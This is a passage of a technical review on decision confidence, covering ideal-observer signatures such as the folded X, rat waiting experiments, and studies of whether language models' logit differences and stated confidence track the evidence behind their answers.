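The line for errors falls because a strong stimulus leads to an error only if the noise outweighs it, and the noise rarely does so by much. When the strength goes from 1 to 2, errors with |d| = 0.2 become about 5.5 times rarer, while errors with |d| = 1 become about 12 times rarer. For any increase in strength, errors with large |d| become rarer by a larger factor than errors with small |d|. So the average on errors must fall for any quantity that increases with |d|, such as the square of d, three times |d| or the posterior probability of being correct. The observer in the table shows the full pattern without having computed a posterior. It stores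 no prior and has no estimate of its own noise.

### Rats that wait for water

The pattern became widely known through an experiment on rats that Adam Kepecs and three colleagues published in 2008. The rats learned to sort odours into two categories, and the experimenters made trials harder by using odours closer to the boundary. In the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the firing rates of many single neurons closely matched the predictions of a confidence model. The experimenters also considered whether the neurons reflected only how often each odour had led to reward. Such neurons would signal a likely reward after every easy odour, even when the rat had just made the wrong choice. The recordings did not readily fit this explanation. When the experimenters delayed the reward, rats were more willing to wait for it on trials where the model predicted higher confidence.

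Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014) extended the waiting test in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*. Ten rats sniffed mixtures of two forms of the same chemical, in ratios from 20:80 to 80:20, and went to a left or right port depending on which form dominated. After a correct choice, the rat received a drop of water after a delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. After an error nothing happened, so the rat eventually gave up and started a new trial. Water normally ended the wait after a correct choice, so Lak and colleagues withheld it on 10% to 15% of correct trials to measure how long the rat would wait.

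This design gives a choice and a graded measure of confidence on the same trial. *Metacognition in human decision-making* describes a well-known experiment that measured monkeys' confidence by sometimes offering a smaller but certain reward as a third option. When a monkey took the sure reward, it made no choice about the stimulus, so there was no answer to score as correct or wrong.

Lak and colleagues also derived how long an ideal rat should wait. The longer the water fails to come, the more likely it is that the choice was wrong. The rat should leave when the expected rate of reward from staying drops below κ, the average rate it could earn by moving on. If C is the confidence at the time of the choice and τ is the time constant of the delays (1.5 seconds here), the best waiting time is

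waiting time = τ × ln[ C/(1 − C) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ]

The first fraction is the odds of being correct, so each additional unit of log-odds adds 1.5 seconds to the time a rat should wait. For example, a rat that could earn one reward every ten seconds elsewhere should wait 4.2 seconds when it is 75% sure and 7.0 seconds when it is 95% sure.

Lak and colleagues estimated each rat's noise from its choices and κ from its overall distribution of waiting times, allowing for animals' less precise timing of long intervals. With these estimates, the model correctly predicted how waiting times varied with difficulty and accuracy. Longer waits accompanied more accurate choices, and as the mixtures became easier, waits grew longer on correct trials and shorter on errors. Inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the relation between waiting and confidence but did not change choice accuracy.

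These results are good evidence for the functional claim that waiting times vary much as an ideal observer's confidence would, but weak evidence about how the rat produces those times. In the model, the probability C is Φ(|d|/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and its log-odds are close to 1.7 times |d|/σ. Without computing a probability, a rat could wait a suitable fixed time plus about 2.5 seconds for each standard deviation in |d|, and stay within about a fifth of a second of the ideal for values of |d| up to 1.5 standard deviations.

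Later recordings bear more directly on the representation claim. In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues argued that a confidence signal should be the same whichever sense the evidence comes from and should guide more than one kind of behaviour. They found single orbitofrontal neurons in rats that encoded confidence in decisions about both smells and sounds, and whose activity predicted how much time the rat would invest. The first requirement resembles Lippl and colleagues' test that a signal should mean the same thing whatever the source of the uncertainty.

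### Where the prediction of 0.75 comes from

Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs formalised the framework in 2016. They derived that average confidence rises on correct trials and falls on errors as the stimulus gets stronger, and that it is exactly 0.75 when the stimulus favours neither answer.

If stimulus strengths are spread evenly over a wide range on both sides of zero, an ideal observer's confidence averages 0.75 when the stimulus is neutral, even though its choices are then correct only half the time. After the observer sees evidence d, its posterior for the strength is a bell curve centred on d. Its confidence is the share of that curve on the chosen side of zero, which is Φ(|d|). When the stimulus is neutral, d consists only of noise, so Φ(|d|) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, and its average is 0.75.

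The observer is calibrated. It is right on 75% of all the trials on which it is 75% sure, but it can't tell which of those trials had a neutral stimulus.

Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, examined how much this result depends on its assumptions. The figure of 0.75 requires evenly spread strengths that make accuracy range from chance to near perfect, symmetrical noise with a single peak, and choices that always follow the sign of d. In their simulations, average confidence for neutral stimuli moved away from 0.75 when they used only a few levels of difficulty, as most experiments do. The fall in confidence on errors still occurred, but it depends on a different assumption, stated by Hangya and colleagues, that the observer has no information about how hard each trial is.

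### Ideal confidence can rise on errors

A driver trying to read a traffic light in heavy rain sees both a blurred colour and the rain. Rausch and Zehetleitner use this example to argue that observers often have two kinds of evidence, one about the answer and one about how reliable the first is. Confidence is the posterior given all the evidence, so an ideal observer has to use both kinds.

The following table compares two ideal observers who receive the same measurements. One knows only that stimulus strengths are spread evenly over a wide range. The other knows the strength on each trial, but not the direction. If the strength is s, the second observer's log-odds for "right" are 2sd.

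| Strength | Difficulty unknown: confidence when correct | Difficulty unknown: confidence on errors | Difficulty known: confidence when correct | Difficulty known: confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

Both observers have smaller values of |d| on their errors when the stimulus is strong. The observer who knows the difficulty multiplies each value by a larger number, which more than offsets the decrease. For that observer, |d| is not a sufficient statistic for confidence, because the same |d| gives different posteriors at different strengths.

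In practice, evidence about difficulty is usually imperfect. In simulated experiments of 4 million trials each, Rausch and Zehetleitner gave observers a noisy cue to each trial's difficulty. With a precise cue, confidence increased with strength on both correct trials and errors, a pattern they call the *double increase pattern*. As they made the cue noisier, the trend on errors flattened and then reversed, and the folded X returned. Using the cue never made confidence a worse predictor of accuracy, and a precise cue made it a better one. So confidence that rises on errors can be a sign of better inference, although some researchers have attributed it to a mental shortcut.

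Experiments on people have found both the folded X and the double increase. Rausch and Zehetleitner cite studies that found a folded X when people compared the rates of clicks in their two ears, judged which of two countries had more inhabitants, or looked for an unequal mixture of black and white squares. But confidence on errors rose as the stimulus became clearer in two experiments with moving dots and one in which people judged the orientation of a briefly shown pattern. Two other studies found roughly constant confidence on errors, and another found a folded X in some participants and a double increase in others.

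Rausch and Zehetleitner suggest that the difference arises from how the experimenters varied difficulty. In the moving-dots tasks, people judged the direction, while difficulty depended on how many dots moved together, which they could see separately from the direction. In the click task, the same two click rates determined both the answer and its difficulty. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing different studies, and the researchers in the moving-dots experiments attributed the rise to decision time. Both explanations could be right, since a quick decision is a cue that the trial was easy.

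Rats can also fail to show the folded X. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports a waiting task in which rats judged the orientation of ambiguous images. Their waiting times increased as the signal in the image became stronger relative to the noise, and did not move in opposite directions on correct trials and errors. A rat that could see how noisy the image was would have reason to do this.

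Adler and Ma had described another exception in 2018. As Rausch and Zehetleitner summarise it, confidence on errors need not fall as the stimulus gets stronger if the stimulus is only probabilistically related to the correct answer. Suppose the experimenter reverses the correct answer at random on one trial in ten. At strength 2, most "errors" are now trials on which the observer saw the dots clearly and the answer happened to be reversed. The mean |d| on errors becomes 0.80, 0.81 and 1.76 at strengths 0, 1 and 2. Ideal confidence can no longer exceed 90%, but it still increases with |d|, so it must be higher for errors at strength 2 than at strength 0.

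The absence of a folded X is therefore weak evidence against the claim that a signal follows the posterior. When a task's difficulty is visible, a researcher who searched the brain for folded Xs could discard neurons that carry ideal confidence and keep neurons that carry only |d|. Rausch and Zehetleitner recommend first measuring the pattern in the animal's or person's behaviour, separately for each task, and fitting competing models to the data.

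### Other rules that produce a folded X

The opposite inference, from a folded X to a Bayesian computation, has a more basic problem because |d| alone produces the pattern. Models of confidence give less artificial examples of this problem.

Le Denmat, Verguts and Desender (2024), in *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, started from a standard model of decisions in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. If e is the evidence accumulated and t is the time it took, the probability that the choice is correct is Φ(|e|/(σ√t)). Learning this probability separately for every combination of evidence and time would take far too long. They proposed that people use a formula with only two adjustable numbers:

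confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α|e| + β)/√t))

α determines how heavily the evidence counts, and β raises or lowers confidence regardless of the evidence. With σ = 1, α = 1.7 and β = 0, evidence of 1 accumulated in one unit of time gives a confidence of 0.846, and the exact probability is 0.841. Le Denmat and colleagues fitted the formula to the exact probabilities on a million simulated trials. The rank correlation between the two was .99, and the formula reproduced the folded X and the other signatures. A rank correlation measures how similarly two quantities order the trials, regardless of their scales, and the signatures also depend mostly on that order.

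The scale matters when confidence changes but performance does not. Le Denmat and colleagues analysed an experiment in which people received made-up feedback that they were doing worse than, about as well as, or better than others. More positive feedback raised later confidence ratings, while accuracy and response times stayed about the same. At most one set of ratings can match the true probability of being correct. The formula accounts for the change through α and β, whereas a fixed read-out of the normative posterior would give the same confidence in all three conditions.

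Tasks with two possible answers also can't distinguish between some Bayesian rules for confidence. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, tested whether confidence follows the posterior of the chosen answer or the difference between the two highest posteriors. With two answers, the rules are equivalent, because a posterior of 0.8 always means a difference of 0.6. With three, posteriors of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.02 give the same confidence as 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 under the first rule, but much lower confidence under the second. The second rule explained people's confidence reports better in a three-choice task.

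*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to seven confidence rules and a task with eight possible answers. Sixty people identified noisy handwritten digits at two levels of difficulty and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. An image-recognition network with randomly varying weights did the same task, accumulating evidence for each digit until the evidence for one digit reached a threshold. Shekhar and colleagues then used each rule to compute the network's confidence from the final evidence. Some rules used posterior probabilities, such as the posterior of the chosen digit. Others used the raw evidence, such as the evidence for the chosen digit alone or the gap between the top two digits.

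People showed a folded X, with average confidence on easier images rising from 3.39 to 3.66 when they were correct and falling from 2.74 to 2.68 when they were wrong. The reported averages for all seven rules also rose on correct trials and fell on errors, although a figure caption makes an exception for the rule based on entropy, which measures how spread out the posterior is. Some of the falls were tiny, such as one rule's drop from 3.01 to 3.00. The comparison used only two levels of difficulty, so it can't show the shape of the lines. The direction of the trend on errors hardly distinguished the rules, but detailed fits to people's ratings did. The gap in raw evidence between the top two digits fitted best, and the posterior of the chosen digit fitted worst.

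Simulated circuits can also produce the folded X. *Adaptive neurons compute confidence in a decision network* describes a model with "confidence neurons" whose average firing rate in the last 10 milliseconds before a decision predicts accuracy. This rate shows opposite trends on correct trials and errors. A folded X in a brain recording is therefore consistent with several circuits, as well as several rules.

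### What the signatures can rule out

The third and fourth signatures exclude some explanations, though other signals are much harder to tell apart. A signal that reflects only stimulus strength cannot predict accuracy among trials of the same strength, and it rises with stimulus strength even on errors. A device that always reports 84.1%, like the one described earlier, shows neither signature, even though it is calibrated on its original task.

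| Signal | Predicts accuracy at fixed strength? | Trend on errors as strength rises |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus strength alone | no | rises |
| Constant 84.1% | no | flat |
| Size of d | yes | falls |
| Size of d plus screen brightness | yes | falls |
| Posterior, difficulty unknown | yes | falls |
| Posterior, difficulty known | yes | rises |

The signatures do not fully establish even the information claim, because a signal that includes irrelevant screen brightness, as in the earlier example, can show them too. If the brightness varies at random, it adds the same average amount to the signal on correct trials and on errors at every strength, so the folded X does not change. All four signatures hold if the observer still chooses by the sign of d and the signal takes its sign from the choice. Kumaran and colleagues, who look for the same signatures in language models, do not generally expect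 them in heuristic signals that include irrelevant information, but the signatures do appear in this example.

An experiment has to vary the noise to show whether confidence follows |d| or the posterior. *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making* (Aitchison, Bang and colleagues, 2015) compared models in which confidence reflects the magnitude of the sensory data with models in which it reflects the probability of being correct. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* objects that the stimuli in that study covered a range in which the models' predictions may differ little. It adds that testing whether observers take their uncertainty into account on each trial requires varying the stimulus's reliability as well as its value.

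A signal equal to |d| would show a folded X at any single noise level, but like the signal 3d described earlier, it would have to be converted into confidence differently at each level.

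## Do a language model's answer scores reflect the evidence behind its choice?

When a language model has to answer "left" or "right", it gives each word a logit and normally picks the word with the larger one. Kumaran and colleagues asked whether the difference between the two logits, LD, behaves like d, the noisy evidence in the ideal observer. The sign of LD gives the model's answer, and its size, |LD|, gives the strength of the preference. They hypothesize that LD = f(d), where f is a strictly increasing function. The alternative is that LD is a heuristic score, which mixes in irrelevant features of the stimulus or combines the relevant ones in a way an ideal observer would not.

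The researchers looked for the four signatures from the previous section in four models that accept images and text. Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B answered directly. Gemini Flash 3 is a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. By the time such a model has stated an answer, its logits are near their extremes, so the researchers cut off its reasoning at 90% of its length and asked for an answer then.

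### Images in place of noise

The researchers tested each model on three visual tasks. In the contrast task, the model compared two grainy patches side by side and chose the one with higher contrast. The difference in contrast ranged from about −0.40 to +0.40 and was positive when the right patch had more contrast. The model answered with the letters M and V, which swapped meanings on half of the trials so that a bias toward one letter would not look like a bias toward one side. In the size task, the model chose the larger of two circles, one above the other. In the shape task, it called a rounded square "angular" or "round". The researchers first found the roundness at which each model switched words and scored its answers against that boundary, so a shape "error" is an answer that differs from the model's own usual answer for that shape.

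The third and fourth signatures need d to vary while stimulus strength stays fixed. In an animal, neural noise provides this variation. These models always give the same logits for the same image, so Kumaran and colleagues made many images at each strength that differed in details irrelevant to the question. They redrew the grain of the patches, shifted the shapes by up to 6 pixels and, in the shape task, changed the overall size by up to 6%.

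They compare this to the moving-dots task, in which experimenters redraw the dots on every trial, but the comparison is close rather than exact. A fresh set of random dots may contain a little more rightward motion than the last one, so even a perfect observer of the screen would sometimes be wrong. In the contrast task, the researchers scaled every patch to exactly its intended contrast. A program that measured contrast from the pixels would get every unequal pair right, and its posterior would always be 0 or 1. The uncertainty arises inside the network, where patches with the same contrast but different grain produce different scores. The posterior in question is therefore that of an imaginary observer who sees only d.

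The scatter in d must also stay about the same size as the stimulus gets stronger. If the scatter doubled when the strength went from 1 to 2, errors would remain equally common and the mean |d| on errors would rise from 0.53 to 1.05. With constant scatter, it falls to 0.37. We can't assume that scatter is constant in a network, but a folded X in the results suggests that it roughly is. Irrelevant detail can therefore take the place of noise in producing the four signatures. Unlike noise, this detail is visible, so a better reader of the same image could notice where the circles were and correct for their positions.

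### The signatures in four models

Qwen's choices followed the stimulus in all three visual tasks, and its average LD rose almost linearly with signed stimulus strength. To test the third signature, Kumaran and colleagues grouped images of similar strength and measured how the log-odds of a correct answer changed with |LD| within each group. The coefficient in the contrast task was 4.12, so an extra tenth of a logit raised the odds of a correct answer by about 50%. To test the fourth, they fitted straight lines to |LD| against contrast difference and found slopes of +8.08 on correct trials and −1.11 on errors. As the contrast difference increased from 0 to 0.4, |LD| therefore rose by about 3.2 logits when Qwen was right and fell by about 0.4 when it was wrong.

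| Model and task | Coefficient of \|LD\| at similar strength | Slope, correct trials | Slope, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, contrast | 4.12 | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen, size | 1.46 | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Qwen, shape | 1.97 | positive | negative |
| Gemma 3, contrast | 0.55 | +48.7 | flat |
| Gemma 3, size | 0.53 | +2.08 | negative |
| Gemma 3, shape | 0.29 | +58.8 | −34.6 |
| Gemma 4, contrast | 0.70 | +58.5 | −12.8 |
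| Gemma 4, shape | 0.21 | +150.9 | −34.6 |
| Gemini, contrast (standardised slopes) | 0.34 | +13.8 | −19.1 |
| Qwen, city populations | 0.31 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Gemma 3, city populations | 0.12 | +0.68 | −0.59 |

The signs of the slopes and coefficients matter more than their sizes, because each model has its own scale of logits. The correct-trial slope for contrast is six times steeper in Gemma 3 than in Qwen, and the coefficient is about an eighth as large. A logit represents less evidence in Gemma 3, much as a unit of the signal 3d represented less evidence than a unit of log-odds.

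The visual tasks had only four groups of strength, so the images within a group still differed somewhat in difficulty, and easier images have both larger |LD| and fewer errors. This probably explains little of the result, because Kumaran and colleagues found that |LD| still improved the prediction of Qwen's errors when they used the exact contrast difference instead of groups. Adding |LD| to the contrast difference raised the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.926. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen error, and guessing gives 0.5.

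The line for errors was flat rather than falling in one case, Gemma 3 on the contrast task, and the researchers treat this as neutral. They excluded Gemma 4 on the size task because it was right only 50.9% of the time. On the shape task, Gemma 4 showed the full folded X, but |LD| predicted errors much less well than stimulus strength did (AUROC 0.815 against 0.908). For an ideal observer with evenly spread stimuli, the two AUROCs would be equal, because swapping the stimulus and d leaves the relation between them unchanged. The researchers sampled more stimuli near the boundary, which favours stimulus strength, so the gap doesn't prove that LD loses information. But a test of direction alone, such as the folded X, could not detect such a loss.

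In the city task, which tested memory, the model chose which of two named large cities had more inhabitants. Stimulus strength was the logarithm of the ratio of their populations. Qwen was right on only 61.8% of 50,000 pairs, but the folded X still appeared in both Qwen and Gemma 3, probably because the population a model recalls for a city varies a good deal around the true value, which scatters LD as a large amount of noise would. |LD| was a poor guide to which answers to trust in this task, with an AUROC of 0.59 in both models.

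### A folded X from bias alone

Qwen had a strong bias against answering "below" in the size task. In the fitted curve, "below" made up about 12.5% of answers when the circles were equal, and reached 50% only when the lower circle was larger by 0.080 on the task's logarithmic scale.

A bias like this can produce both of the stricter signatures without any scatter. Suppose the score is exactly the stimulus minus 0.08. At strength 0.02, the score is −0.10 when the upper circle is larger, and the answer "above" is correct. When the lower circle is larger, the score is −0.06, and the same answer is wrong. At strength 0.06, the two scores are −0.14 and −0.02. |LD| is therefore larger on correct trials than on errors at each strength. As strength increases, |LD| rises from 0.10 to 0.14 on correct trials and falls from 0.06 to 0.02 on errors.

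Gemma 3 was biased in the same direction. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the within-strength test for it with correctness defined by the model's own boundary, and |LD| still predicted correctness. For Qwen, bias is less of a concern in the contrast result, where the shift was only 0.019, than in the city result. Qwen favoured the first city named so much that it was indifferent only when the second had about 1.7 times as many inhabitants.

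Bias is also a case where LD can determine the posterior but |LD| does not. Suppose the stimulus is +1 or −1, as in the first section, and the score is d − 1. A measurement of 1.2 gives a score of +0.2, and the answer "+1" is right with probability 0.917. A measurement of 0.8 gives a score of −0.2, and the answer "−1" is right with probability 0.168. Dividing |LD| by a single constant would give both answers the same confidence.

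### The abstention test

If LD acts as confidence, it should help determine when a model abstains. Kumaran and colleagues showed Qwen its earlier answers to the contrast task and told it to withhold each one unless it estimated at least a 60% chance that the answer was correct. Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials. Of the answers it kept, 99.95% were correct, compared with 92.2% of all its original answers. |LD| predicted abstention better than the contrast difference did (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796), and adding the contrast difference to |LD| raised the AUROC only to 0.843.

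The researchers describe the policy as close to a simple threshold on |LD|, because Qwen's decisions agreed with those of an ideal threshold rule on 91.6% of trials. This figure overstates the match, because two policies that each abstain at random on 87.7% of trials would agree on 78% of them. If the ideal rule commits as often as Qwen did, about a third of the answers Qwen committed to were not among those with the largest |LD|. This hardly reduced accuracy, because most of Qwen's answers were right anyway.

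Qwen was also far more cautious than the instruction required. The answers it withheld were correct 91.2% of the time, so a system that treated its score as a probability would have committed to nearly all of them. Kumaran and colleagues chose the 60% wording because Qwen almost always committed under looser prompts and almost always abstained under stricter ones. The test is evidence that the decision to abstain depends on something closely related to the order of the scores. It does not support the representation claim as stated in the first section, which predicts that a system told to act at 60% will find the cut-off that corresponds to 60%.

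### Blurred scenes

The full pattern disappeared in more complex images. Kumaran and colleagues used CLEVR, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects, and asked Qwen and Gemini whether two groups of objects were equal in number or whether a certain kind of object was present. They varied the difficulty by blurring the pictures. Blur favours neither answer, so the first two signatures don't apply. |LD| still helped to predict which answers were correct, raising the AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072 over blur alone. On correct trials, |LD| rose as the picture became clearer. On errors, it was roughly flat in three of the four analyses and rose slightly in the fourth, Qwen's counting.

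The researchers conclude that these results neither confirm nor refute their hypothesis. Nobody has specified how blur affects d, so nobody can derive how ideal confidence should behave. The model may be using irrelevant information, ignoring relevant information or combining it all in a non-Bayesian way. This caution is reasonable, but it also applies to the city task, where the population ratio is only a stand-in for whatever a model recalls about the two cities. Kumaran and colleagues still count the folded X there as support. This makes their test weak, because its results can only support the hypothesis or be inconclusive.

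A flat or rising line on errors might also come from a score that takes the blur into account, which would be a more favorable explanation for the models. Blur is easy to see, and Rausch and Zehetleitner showed that an observer who can see how hard a trial is should become more confident on clear trials even when it is wrong.

Even the weaker finding is doubtful for Qwen. It tended to answer yes, so the researchers kept only the questions whose correct answer was yes, and on those questions every "yes" is correct. A score that did not depend on the picture, and equaled 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, would be "correct" 84% of the time. Its average size would be 1.29 on correct trials and 0.53 on errors, so its size would seem to predict accuracy at every level of blur. Gemini's results don't have this problem because they include both kinds of question.

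### Heuristic scores that pass

Kumaran and colleagues conclude from the simple visual and memory tasks that LD is an increasing function of a latent decision variable that is sufficient in principle to compute the posterior under the experimenter's model of the task. They add that the signatures can't establish whether |LD| is a transformed posterior or only raw evidence, and that the internal representations behind the behaviour have yet to be found. They therefore make the information claim from the first section but not the implementation claim.

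Their argument for it relies on the claim that heuristic scores generally fail the third and fourth signatures. The experiment's design gives a reason for doubt, since at a fixed strength, LD varies only because irrelevant details of the image affect it. This variation is the "noise" in their experiment, but a score that mixes in irrelevant information is also their example of a heuristic.

A thought experiment by Kumaran and colleagues illustrates the same point. A model has to choose which of two items it has seen more often during a session, but it can't separate familiarity gained in the session from general familiarity with the item. They warn that the signatures need not hold in such a case. Whether they do depends on how general familiarity is distributed. Suppose it varies from pair to pair in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the session, and adds to ordinary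 noise of the same size. As strength goes from 0 to 1 to 2, the mean size of the score then rises from 1.13 to 1.58 to 2.23 on correct trials and falls from 1.13 to 0.83 to 0.64 on errors. The score shows a perfect folded X even though it is contaminated by general familiarity by design.

Scores that combine relevant evidence badly can also produce a folded X. Of the rules that Shekhar and colleagues tested, even the one that ignores all evidence for the digits not chosen produced this pattern. Its average ratings rose from 3.40 to 3.47 on correct trials and fell from 3.16 to 3.09 on errors.

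The information claim also requires that nothing else in the data change the odds once LD is known, which the simple visual experiments did not test. In CLEVR, features of the scene and the question improved the prediction of errors even after accounting for blur and |LD|. Some of these features, such as the number of steps in the question, were available to the model.

Showing the same pair of circles at several positions and averaging the scores would test this directly. If the average gives more accurate answers than a single score, then position was affecting LD, and an observer who knew the position could have improved on LD. The test would distinguish a score distorted by visible details from one that is sufficient for the whole image.

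### Varying the reliability of the evidence

A different experiment would show whether LD follows the posterior or only the strength of the raw evidence. Kumaran and colleagues take the second possibility from *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2024).

As with human confidence, the experimenter has to vary the noise as well as the strength. In the toy task, the noise could have a standard deviation of 1 on some trials and 2 on others. If the score is d itself, answers with a score of size 1 are right 88% of the time when the noise is low and 62% when it is high. If the score is the posterior log-odds, answers with a score of size 1 are right 73% of the time in both conditions.

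In the contrast task, one could add visual static of two strengths to the patches while keeping the same contrast differences. One would first check that heavier static scatters LD more widely among images with the same difference, then choose the divisor T on the clear images and apply it unchanged to the others. If confidence still matched accuracy, LD would be adjusting for reliability, whereas overconfidence would suggest that LD is closer to raw evidence.

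Experiments of this kind are practical. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) introduces BayesBench, a set of tasks, such as judging the ratio of two line lengths, in which the experimenter controls the uncertainty of the stimulus. Capable models behaved consistently with Bayesian inference, but some highly accurate ones did not adopt robust strategies for combining uncertain information. High accuracy on clear images therefore does not reliably predict how a model would do on this test.

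Adding a third answer, as Li and Ma did, would also help. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev argue in *Probability versus Evidence* that the two kinds of rule are hard to tell apart in large part because studies rely on two-choice tasks.

### Confidence in words

Users rarely see logits and instead read statements such as "I am 95% sure", which may have a different source. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) distinguishes two accounts. On a first-order account, the stated number is a readout of the same token probabilities that determined the answer. On a second-order account, the model separately evaluates how well the answer fits the question.

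*Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of GPT-4, a model from 2023, with that of 87 Japanese speakers. The speakers and GPT-4 answered the same 60 general-knowledge questions about Japan, 20 in each of three formats, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100% after each answer. GPT-4 answered the full set 87 times.

| Format | GPT-4: answers correct | GPT-4: mean confidence when right / wrong | GPT-4: AUROC | People: mean confidence when right / wrong | People: AUROC |
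|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices | 87% | 96 / 91 | 0.73 | 78 / 57 | 0.70 |
| Four choices | 88% | 96 / 99 | 0.40 | 77 / 51 | 0.76 |
| Open answer | 78% | 96 / 85 | 0.78 | 74 / 36 | 0.81 |

GPT-4 was more accurate than the people and much more confident, with its stated confidence averaging between 93% and 97% in every format. With two choices or an open answer, small differences in its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's much larger differences did. With four choices, its stated confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but that result may come from very few questions. An error rate of 12% on 20 questions means two or three mistakes per run, and accuracy varied so little between runs that they were probably the same mistakes each time.

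Yoshizawa and colleagues also looked for the folded X. In people, confidence was higher on correct answers and the gap tended to widen on easier questions, although confidence in wrong answers rose again on the easiest quarter. In GPT-4 the gap was weaker and depended on the format. They conclude that GPT-4's confidence reflects structural properties of its output rather than genuine monitoring of its own uncertainty. The experiment can't establish this, because they measured only the answers and the stated numbers. The missing folded X also tells us little, because they defined difficulty as the share of correct answers to a trivia question and did not control the evidence. The study does show a functional failure, since GPT-4's stated percentages were not the probabilities that its answers were correct.

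The probabilities a model assigns to its words aren't automatically posteriors. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that describes a patient with the phrase "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with probability 0.15. After a harmless rewording of the prompt, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The two phrases mean the same thing and their total stays at 0.60, but the most likely phrase has changed. The total is still only a measurement, and calibrating it on cases with known answers might show that it corresponds to a posterior of 0.51. In Dixon's tests on two models, estimates built from phrase probabilities did better than the numbers the models printed.

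*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compares confidence computed from the answer tokens' probabilities with stated confidence on the same trials. Four non-reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence, then later saw their answers again and either committed to them or abstained. Confidence computed from token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. When both were used to predict correctness, stated confidence uniquely accounted for a median of only about 2% of the explained variance.

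The model's stated confidence, rated on a scale of labelled classes, predicted its later decision to commit better than it predicted correctness in all eight combinations of model and question set, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the difference was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight. Kumaran points out that such a gap could arise even if the rating contains nothing but imperfect information about the truth. If a model commits whenever its stated confidence exceeds 80%, for example, the rating will predict the decision perfectly and the truth less well. He therefore removed from the ratings everything they shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit, but it predicted correctness hardly better than chance.

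Kumaran interprets stated confidence as a readout of the model's readiness to stand by its answer. In two Gemma models, internal activity just after an answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain. It predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, and the two predictions relied on nearly independent directions in the activity.

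## If a posterior can be decoded from a network, does the network represent it?

Besides studying outputs such as answer scores and stated confidence, researchers can record the activity inside a brain or a network and train a decoder to predict the posterior from it. If the decoder succeeds, the activity carries the necessary information, but the same decoder might do equally well on the raw input.

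In the first section, measurements of 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1 added up to 1.2, which gives a posterior of 0.917 for +1. Suppose a layer of three artificial neurons just copies these measurements. A decoder trained on the layer will learn to add the three activities, double the total and apply the logistic function, and will report 0.917. All of the inference happens in the decoder. In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) call crediting the layer with this inference the *readout fallacy*. Raw data are always a sufficient statistic, so a flexible enough decoder can compute the posterior from any faithful copy of the input.

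Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, draw the safe conclusion that a decoder can help reveal that a brain region contains some information in a format the decoder can use. Pouget, Beck and colleagues (2013) made a stronger claim in *Probabilistic brains*, that there is strong behavioural and physiological evidence that the brain both represents probability distributions and performs inference with them. This is a claim about representation and something close to a claim about implementation, and a successful decoder alone supports neither.

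### Population codes and sampling codes

Theories of how neurons might represent a distribution differ in the format they propose. The 2006 paper by Ma, Beck, Latham and Pouget introduced *probabilistic population codes*, which make use of the fact that a neuron's spike count varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same. Suppose neuron A fires six spikes on average when the dots drift right and two when they drift left, while neuron B does the reverse. If the counts vary independently and follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, then with even prior odds

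log-odds for "right" = (spikes from A − spikes from B) × ln 3

Five spikes from A and three from B give odds of 9 to 1, or a posterior of 0.9. For a stimulus s with many possible values, such as an orientation, the general form is

log P(s given r) = h₁(s)r₁ + h₂(s)r₂ + … + b(s) + constant

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the neurons' activities, the weights h depend only on s, and b(s) includes the prior. The logarithm of the posterior is therefore a linear function of the activity.

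This format makes it easy to combine evidence. If a second pair of neurons with the same tuning fires four and three spikes, a later stage can add the counts to get nine and six. The difference of three gives odds of 27 to 1, as Bayes' rule gives for two independent sources with odds of 9 to 1 and 3 to 1.

The code also adjusts for reliability. If lower contrast halves every average rate, A fires on average three spikes for rightward motion and one for leftward motion. The ratio is still 3, so the formula stays the same. But the typical difference between the counts shrinks from four spikes to two, so the posterior becomes less extreme. A later stage doesn't need to know the contrast, whereas it did for the signal 3d from the first section.

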